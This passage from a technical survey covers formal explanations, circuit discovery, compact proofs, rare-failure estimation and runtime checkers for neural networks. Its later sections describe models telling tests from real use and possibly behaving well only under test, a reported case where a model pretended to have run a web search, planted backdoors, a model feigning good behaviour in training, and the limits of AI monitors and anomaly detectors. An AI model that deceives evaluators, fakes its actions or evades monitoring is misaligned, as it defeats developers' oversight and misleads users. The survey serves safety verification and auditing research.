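An earlier paper, *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025), reverses the definition and studies conditions that every input with a given output must meet. The pump claim is then that "x2 = 1" is a necessary reason for a release. Checking a necessary reason is again coNP-complete for neural networks. One step of the proof uses the impossible condition "1 = 0", which is a necessary reason for an output only if the network never produces that output. The check is easy for binary decision diagrams because an auditor can test each part of the condition separately.

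All the strongest necessary reasons for an output describe the same set of inputs, because joining two necessary conditions with "and" gives another necessary condition. To find such a reason, a program tests each possible part separately and keeps those that are necessary. With n binary features there are n² + n parts to test, since each feature can equal 0 or 1 and each pair of features can be equal or different. That makes 20 parts for the pump and 10,100 for a model with 100 features.

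For a release by controller B, only "x2 = 1" passes, and for controller A, no condition does. The strongest necessary reason therefore distinguishes the safe controller from the unsafe one, which the global sufficient reason of Bassan and colleagues cannot do. For B, it is the safety claim itself. For a neural network, each test is a verification query that may be hard, so an auditor with a single claim to prove should run only the test she needs. The method also misses true statements that contain an "or". For example, controller A never releases without either a prescription or the override, but the program doesn't test that condition.

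Sufficient reasons for an output are not unique in this way, because joining two of them with "or" produces a condition outside the permitted language. For example, Controller A releases if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 and x4 are both 1, and neither condition includes the other. Calautti and colleagues prove that for neural networks, deciding whether a sufficient condition can be widened to cover more inputs without losing any it already covers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even though the explanation is global. In these cases, whether the best explanation is unique predicts how hard it is to compute better than whether it is local or global.

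### Inputs of unlimited length

All these results assume a fixed number of features, which limits the size of a counterexample. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens that in theory can have any length. To check the claim that such a model never takes a forbidden action, an auditor could run it on every sequence of one token, then every sequence of two, and so on. She would eventually find a violation if one existed, but otherwise the search would never end. Whether a better method can always settle the claim depends on what the idealised transformer can compute. If a class of models can imitate every computer program, no algorithm can decide for every model in the class whether it ever takes a forbidden action, because the same algorithm could decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. A deployed model with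 a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so the claim is decidable in principle, but there are far too many inputs to check one by one.

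## Circuits that match a model on some inputs or on all

Sufficient reasons and feature scores explain an output in terms of the model's inputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks learn, explain it in terms of the network's internal components. A circuit is a subset of these components that is said to produce a given behaviour. The components may be single units or larger parts, such as the filters of an image model.

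To test a circuit, a researcher runs the network with only the circuit working normally and compares its output with the full network's. In ablation, she sets the other components to a constant, usually zero. In patching, she gives them the values they had on a different input, or their average over many inputs.

In the network version of controller A, a prescription unit outputs 1 when there is a prescription and the dose is within the limit, and an override unit outputs 1 when the override is on and someone has entered the code. The controller releases the drug if either unit outputs 1. Suppose an engineer claims that the prescription unit is the circuit for releasing the drug, and ablates the override unit. The circuit still gives the same output as controller A on 13 of the 16 inputs.

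A circuit is faithful on a set of inputs if it agrees with the model on all of them. This circuit is faithful on any log in which the override and the code never occur together, but it differs from A on three inputs. Two of those are the inputs on which A releases an over-limit dose, so, as with a surrogate model, proving the safety claim for the circuit does not prove it for the pump.

Whether a circuit matches the model also depends on the values given to the other components. On (1,0,0,0), A holds, and so does the circuit with the override unit set to 0. If the engineer instead patches in 1, the unit's value on (0,0,1,1), the pump releases. Critics of zero-ablation object that zero is an arbitrary value that some units may never output in normal use.

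### The cost of finding a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find circuits in layered networks of ReLU units. A sufficient circuit is a set of connected units that reproduces the network's output when all other units are removed. The whole network always qualifies, so the interesting question is whether there is a sufficient circuit C with at most k units. For a network M, the local and global versions are:

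Local, for a given input x: ∃C: C(x) = M(x)

Global: ∃C ∀x: C(x) = M(x)

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local version is NP-complete and the global version Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked on one input by running the circuit and the network once each. Checking it globally requires showing that no input makes them differ, which is a coNP question. The global problem therefore adds a "for every input" condition inside the local problem's "there exists a circuit".

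The local problem is still hard because there are so many sets of units to choose from. For example, a network could have one unit for each person in a group and one for each pair who know each other. An input unit switches on all the person units, a pair unit fires if the units for both people are on, and the output fires if at least six pair units do. A circuit of 12 units can then make the output fire only if it contains the input, the output, four person units and the six pair units that link them, which means the four people all know one another. Finding a group of a given size whose members all know one another is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

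The hardness proof for the global problem starts from a question about covers. Suppose a list of regions, each fixing three features, is known to contain every input. Can k of the regions do the same? The network has a unit for each region and outputs 1 if any of them fires, which is always. A circuit that keeps only k of these units matches the network on every input exactly when those k regions are still a cover. (Some extra units prevent the circuit from saving space elsewhere.)

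These results affect how much a SAT solver can help. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and modern solvers often succeed on formulas far too large to search exhaustively. A program can turn the local problem into such a formula, with variables for which units the circuit keeps and what they output on x. It cannot translate the global problem into a single formula in polynomial time unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class. It could instead call the solver repeatedly, each time looking for an input on which the latest candidate circuit fails and requiring the next candidate to match the model on that input as well, but this might take exponentially many rounds.

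For the smallest sufficient reasons of neural networks, the order of complexity is the reverse of that for circuits, since the local problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and the global one is coNP-complete. A sufficient reason for one decision must guarantee that decision for every setting of the features it leaves free, while a local circuit only has to match the model on the given input. A network also has only one global sufficient reason that can't be shrunk, but it may have many such circuits that match it on every input.

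### Which gaps are proved

Adolfi and colleagues also classify other questions about circuits. In this table, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP-hard" means the same for coNP.

| Question | Local | Global | Is the global version harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Yes, if the classes differ |
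| Is there one that also cannot be shrunk? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Open |
| Can ablating, clamping or patching at most k units have the intended effect on the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Open |
| Do some k units include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Open |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | Open |

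An entry such as "NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" gives a lower and an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. The global ablation problem might turn out to be NP-complete, and so no harder than the local one. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the separation they proved for sufficient circuits also holds for other questions. One passage in their paper can be read to mean that both the local and global versions of ablation and clamping (fixing units at a chosen value) are NP-complete, but their list of results includes this only for the local versions.

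Even a nearly smallest circuit is hard to find. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. The problem is hard even for shallow networks. These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

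### Circuits that are easy to find

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker but feasible goal. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal stops the circuit from matching the network. Adolfi and colleagues find such a circuit for a given input by binary search. They list the units in some order and remove them from the front. The output matches with no units removed but not with all of them removed, so the match must break somewhere in the list. The program tests the circuit with half the units removed, then continues in the half of the list where the match must break. It ends with two circuits that differ by one unit, only the larger of which matches. For 1,000 units, this takes about ten tests.

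The resulting circuit may contain many units that do nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares definitions of a minimal circuit on a network whose six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1⊕x2, x1⊕x2 and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines the six outputs with ⊕, so the duplicates cancel and the output is always x2.

- All six components together are quasi-minimal, because removing the first changes the output. But the sixth does nothing.
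- The first three components are locally minimal, which means that removing any single one breaks the circuit. But the second and third can go together, because they cancel.
- The second and fourth components are subset-minimal, since together they give x2 and neither does so alone.
- The first component alone is cardinally minimal.

The first component alone matches the network on every input, and so do the second and fourth together. These two circuits share no components, so their overlap computes nothing. The argument that shows global sufficient reasons are unique therefore fails for circuits.

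Some automated circuit-discovery methods remove one component at a time as long as the output changes little. Adolfi and colleagues argue that methods this fast are unlikely to solve the hard problems and are better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why they often return circuits with superfluous parts. Nobody has established how hard it is to find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the model on every input. The same binary search would work with a verifier, but each of its ten or so tests would be a verification query.

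### Simplified models that diverge on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier positions each model's second layer attends to. One method kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

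With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, which makes the model attend only to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original on every test set except the one with brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

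They found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. After they simplified a single attention head (a component that brings in information from other positions), the model agreed with the original on 75% of such predictions in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

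The difference in complexity between local and global circuits is only weakly linked to illusions of this kind, although Adolfi and colleagues say it "partly explains" them. Friedman and colleagues did not search for small circuits, so the difficulty of that search cannot have directly caused their results. Even a perfect search would not prevent these illusions, because a circuit chosen to match the model on known inputs may not match it on others. The prescription unit in the pump, for example, takes no effort to find but fails on three inputs.

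Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The data used to simplify the model may lack features that matter on other inputs, or the model may represent those features so weakly that the simplification discards them. If the first is right, more varied data would narrow the gap without anyone solving a harder problem. Complexity does help explain why researchers test circuits on datasets, since checking a circuit on every input is much harder.

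### Circuits with a verified neighbourhood

Between a few known inputs and every possible input, there is a middle option. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that stay close to the network throughout a small neighbourhood of chosen images. If f is the network, f_C the circuit with its other components fixed, and Z the union of the neighbourhoods, the requirement is

∀z in Z: |f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ

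Verifiers normally analyse one network, but this condition compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore take a copy of the network, set every component outside the circuit to zero, and place it beside the full network so that both receive the same input. The pair forms a single larger network, and a verifier can search it for an input in Z on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on branch and bound.

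Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, working backwards from the last layers. The verified version removes a component only if the verifier proves that the condition still holds throughout Z. The version they call sampling-based removes it if the condition still holds on the images themselves.

They ran both versions on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images from which a network predicts a value for steering an aircraft). They took at least 100 batches of three test images from each dataset and looked for one circuit per batch. They then checked whether each circuit was robust, meaning it met the condition throughout the neighbourhoods.

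| Dataset | Sampled circuits that were robust | Verified circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled and verified | Average time for a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 180 seconds |

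The sampled circuits took less than a second each. The verified circuits' 100% result follows from the design of the search, which never removes a component without a proof. The experiment also shows that verified circuits need only slightly more components, and that circuits that match the model on the original images often stop matching it when those images change very slightly. In the CIFAR-10 test, the largest permitted change to an image is almost invisible.

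For the three classification datasets, a circuit counts as robust here only if the score of the correct class stays within a tolerance, so a circuit can fail the test and still choose the right class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed.

They also checked whether circuits depend on the values patched into components outside the circuit. A circuit passed if its output on the chosen images stayed within the tolerance for every combination of values that those components can take on inputs in the neighbourhood. Of the circuits found by setting the outside components to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the dataset and the method.

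Suppose a circuit must pass both tests, and the neighbourhood for the patched values includes the one for the inputs. Then, under one further condition, adding components to a circuit that passes can never make it fail, so the one-at-a-time search ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Also under these conditions, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every "blocking set", a set of components whose removal breaks the full network's match. This corresponds to the relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons.

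These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of three chosen images. On MNIST, each of the 784 pixel values may change by at most 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a neighbourhood contains about one part in 10¹³³² of all possible images (nearly all of which are noise), so covering every possible image this way is infeasible. Enlarging the neighbourhoods also makes the circuits less useful as explanations. With changes of up to 0.05, the verified circuits kept on average about 29 of the 34 neurons in the MNIST network's hidden and output layers.

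Within a neighbourhood, the network's score is always within δ of a verified circuit's, so the circuit could support a safety claim by serving as the reference model in Wei and colleagues' method. But the verifier has to analyse the whole network as well as the circuit to establish this closeness. An auditor who needs only the safety claim could run the verifier on the network alone, which is a smaller problem. The circuit is worth the extra work if she also wants to know which components are responsible.

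### How an explanation can shorten a proof

A mechanistic explanation can also help prove a claim about all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running each model on every input proves this, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

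Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models find the largest number. Each model has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

This explanation lets a proof treat the parts of the model separately. One part determines how much attention each number gets, another determines what the head copies from it, and a third passes the last number directly to the output. Because the head adds up separate contributions from the four positions, the proof can cover mixed sequences by checking simpler ones with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The order of the numbers has a small effect, for which the proof assumes the worst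 case. The proof takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the model on every input. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, slightly below the true figure.

If the explanation is poor or even wrong, the proof guarantees less, possibly only an accuracy near zero, but the guarantee is still valid. This is because the proof assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. Ordinary ablation sets these parts to zero or to an average, which may hide what they do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, and lists work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues as later examples of the method.

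The 95.3% figure is an average over all inputs, so it allows for errors on about 787,000 of them. Proving a universal safety claim this way would require scoring each output 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, then showing that the average over all inputs is guaranteed to be exactly 1. Whether a compact proof can do this depends on how much of the network the explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. One that simplified the calculation further needed only about two million operations, but its guarantee fell to 70%. The researchers identify unexplained "noise" as a main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Suppose ten components each shift a score by 0.1 in unrelated directions. The shifts largely cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that can't show that they cancel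 has to allow for a total of 1, and with more components this worst case soon becomes too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

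## Claims that an action is rare, and checks at every decision

When nobody can prove that a model never takes a forbidden action, a developer can still claim that the action is rare, or check each decision before it takes effect and claim that no forbidden action gets through. Neither of these weaker claims needs evidence about every possible input, so evidence about single decisions can support them better than it supports the claim that the model never takes the action.

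### What a run of safe decisions shows

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from the distribution that the model will face in use, and the model handles all of them safely. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ᴺ

The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run would be. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

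p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A million safe decisions therefore give an upper bound of three failures per million. If the model then makes a billion decisions, the test can't rule out about 3,000 failures, though there may be none. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one failure in a billion decisions is at most 5%, the tester would need about 60 billion safe samples, which is 60 times the number of decisions in the deployment.

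### What guaranteed explanations add

Local explanations with a guarantee can lower the bound, because a failure can only happen outside their regions. If the regions together hold a share m of the probability, then

Pr(failure) ≤ 1 − m

For controller A, the explanations {x2, x3} and {x2, x4} cover six of the eight over-limit inputs. If all eight are equally likely, m is 3/4 and the bound is 1/4. This bound is exact, because A releases the drug on both of the remaining inputs. An auditor who stopped after the first explanation would get a bound of 1/2, which is correct but twice the true probability. If staff instead switch on the override 1% of the time and, independently, enter the code 1% of the time, the same explanations give a bound of 1 in 10,000.

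The auditor has to know m, and estimating it from a random sample gains her nothing. If all N sampled inputs fall inside the regions, the rule of three limits the uncovered share to 3/N, which is the bound she would have got by just watching the outputs. But if she can calculate m, she can spend all her tests on the uncovered inputs. When N random samples from that part show no failure, the bound at 95% confidence is

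Pr(failure) ≤ (1 − m) · 3/N

With m = 0.999 and a million samples, the bound is three in a billion, a thousand times lower than the bound from a million samples spread over the whole domain. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, so this option remains theoretical for them.

### When test inputs differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that the samples are independent. If a thousand testers each send a thousand variations of one message, the million results may provide little more information than a thousand independent samples, and the bound is then closer to 3 in 1,000.

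It also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. An attacker who knows the pump's maintenance code can enter it every time, even if it rarely appears in the test data. A planted backdoor is an extreme case, since the failure may be impossible to find without a secret key that lets its holder trigger it every time.

The assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as real ones is hard to meet even without an attacker. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from standard test suites as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its judgments seemed to rest mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might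 behave well only when tested, in which case a long run of safe test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

The OpenAI team tried to reduce this problem by simulating a deployment. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

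Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have corrected. On average, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no more accurate than assuming each rate would be unchanged from the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

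Williams and colleagues also warn that simulations can miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft and other life-critical systems ran into this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems whose probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ during a mission of one to ten hours. If the probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy of the system would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. To show by the rule of three that the failure rate is this low, they would need about three times as much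 testing, with no failures.

Some statistical models extrapolate a program's reliability from shorter tests, using how fast its failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.077% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data.

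Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten inputs a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls to 1.32 years for the same target. An AI model that advises on one decision a day might be such a system. However, testers also have to judge whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than running the program.

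Other software reliability specialists agree that this is difficult. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

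### Estimating what random sampling misses

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for random sampling. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the change. Suppose again that staff switch on the override and enter the code 1% of the time each. A tester can instead draw inputs in which each happens half the time. On over-limit doses, controller A then releases in a quarter of her samples. She gives each of these releases the weight

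(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004

The estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A few hundred samples are enough, whereas ordinary sampling with that many would probably not have produced a single release.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random English words and fragments of Python code, and asked how often each model would choose a particular next token. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

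Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that lead to the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target. Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than naive sampling.

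Importance sampling still depends on finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. A search for such an input would fail, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This is why they remain interested in methods that use the model's internals. To guard against models that behave well only in training, they also suggest that a tester could choose a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive, and estimate how likely a catastrophic action is under it. Their experiments are far from this goal, since they cover only single tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent.

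In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and distributions and found that the importance-sampling methods often estimate a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no suitable input. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

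Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, the probability of reaching the last is one in a million, but the method never has to estimate anything rarer than 1 in 10. It searches among internal activations instead of texts, which requires a statistical model of what normal activations look like. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it scored better than QLD on two of the three transformers and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD scored better. A safety auditor has reason to prefer the second scoring, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Neither method gives an upper bound, however, because even an estimate that usually errs on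 the high side can sometimes be too low.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, although none of the queries looks dangerous by itself.

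In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten highest scores. In this part of the distribution, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend the line to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment will be.

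Most of their misuse tests concerned 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions, and the team usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

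These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. They assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also need a trend in the test scores to extend. A model that acts only on one particular pattern of 40 bits produces no such trend, because every other query has exactly zero probability of triggering the action.

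### Checking each decision before it takes effect

Instead of estimating how often a model will fail, a developer can stop its failures from taking effect. Suppose a hospital fits controller A's pump with a valve that stays shut whenever the dose is over the limit. The drug now flows only if

x2 and [(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)]

This is the same rule as controller B's, so the safety claim is true of the pump with its valve, although it is still false of controller A. An engineer has to examine only the valve to prove the claim, and the proof would be the same if A were a neural network with billions of weights. But the claim is now about the whole system, and it holds only while every release has to pass through the valve. If a maintenance program can pump the drug through another line, the proof no longer applies.

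Some rules concern the reasons for a decision, and for these the check can be a local explanation. Suppose a lender promises that no automatic decision will depend on the applicant's age, meaning that changing only the age would not change the result. For each application, the system reruns the model with every other age from 18 to 100, which takes 82 extra runs. If the result never changes, the system issues the decision. Otherwise it passes the application to a member of staff. The promise then holds for every automatic decision, including those about next year's applicants, even though the model itself may depend on age for many applicants. The checks only have to cover the decisions the system actually makes, rather than all possible applications.

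Other explanations take longer to check. For a neural network, confirming a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, so a verifier may not finish before the decision is due. To keep its guarantee, the system must treat an unfinished check as a failed one. That can also cause harm, since a pump that withholds a dose whenever a check is unfinished may leave a patient without a needed drug. If the rule concerns sequences, such as two doses within four hours, the checker also needs a record of earlier decisions.

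### When the checker makes mistakes

It's easy to build a valve that reads one number, but "harmful medical advice" has no such simple test. The checker may then be another AI model, which makes mistakes too. Suppose a model proposes a forbidden action once in 100,000 decisions, and the checker misses 1% of these proposals. The probability that a forbidden action takes effect is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷

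In a billion decisions, the model proposes about 10,000 forbidden actions and the checker misses 100 of them, so the claim is again only that the action is rare. Suppose the checker also stops 0.1% of acceptable decisions by mistake. A person who reviews the stopped decisions will then see about a million false alarms, or roughly 100 for each forbidden action.

The 1% has to be the checker's miss rate on the forbidden actions this model proposes. If the checker learned from data similar to the model's, it may fail on the same inputs. In the worst case, it misses all 10,000 proposals and the system is no safer than the model alone.

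Butler and Finelli analyse a similar problem in systems where separate teams each write a version of the same program. In their example, three versions vote on each output, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent and the system runs once a second, the chance of system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they are not independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

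Measuring the checker's miss rate has the same limits as other testing. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses at most one forbidden action in a million, a developer would need to test it on about three million realistic examples of such actions, and it would have to catch them all.

### Comparing a decision with trusted ones

A checker could also look at how the model arrived at its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) proposes asking whether a new output arises for the same reasons as the outputs in a trusted set. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but may not report.) Christiano developed the idea with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model might predict the same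 picture of the diamond through different computations, either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

In this method, researchers first find an explanation of why the model gives its usual output on trusted inputs, where they know nobody has tampered with anything. A program then tests whether that explanation still accounts for the output on each new input. People don't need to be able to understand the explanation, so the method may be useful even where mechanistic interpretability fails.

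If the prescription unit in the network version of controller A caused every release in the trusted set, a detector would flag any release that only the override unit causes. It would catch both violations, (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), but it would also flag (0,1,1,1), a permitted release with a safe dose.

To remove that false alarm, an engineer might add (0,1,1,1) to the trusted set. But on this input and on both violations, the prescription unit outputs 0 and the override unit outputs 1. A detector that reads only these units can't distinguish the safe release from the unsafe ones, so it now misses both violations. The detector's results therefore depend on which decisions the engineer trusts and which units the detector reads.

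A similar difficulty arises if a model behaves well during training only to gain an opportunity to act against its developers later. Its good and bad behaviour could then have the same underlying reason, and a detector that compares only underlying reasons would not flag the bad behaviour. A detector that compares reasons in finer detail may flag it, but may also flag harmless responses to new situations.

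Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests many detectors on language models deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on only some tasks. The paper concludes that these detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

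The *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* from EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes detectors that estimate how much each internal component contributes to an output. None consistently did better than simpler detectors that use only the components' activations. Detection worked better when the group's interpretability team judged whole batches of inputs together. A batch result can show a developer that something has changed, but it comes too late to stop a single decision unless the system holds back the whole batch. The team also found it fairly easy to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a classifier, but it did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

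## What interpretability evidence for language models covers

Verifiers can't yet handle the largest language models, so most evidence about how these models work comes from examining particular outputs. The main kinds of evidence cover very different sets of inputs:

| Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| An attribution graph, which traces the internal steps behind one output | One prompt |
| A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | One answer |
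| Average connections between a model's internal components | A dataset |
| A monitor that reads the model's internal activity during use | Every output it checks |
| A complete list of the concepts the model can represent | Every input, if three demanding premises hold |

### How an attribution graph explains one output

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that the neurons in these layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

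Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. They call its units features. These are internal features, unlike the input features of a pump controller or a loan model. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · (penalty for active features)

The penalty keeps most internal features inactive at any moment, so each one tends to represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, and about 235 are active per token on average.

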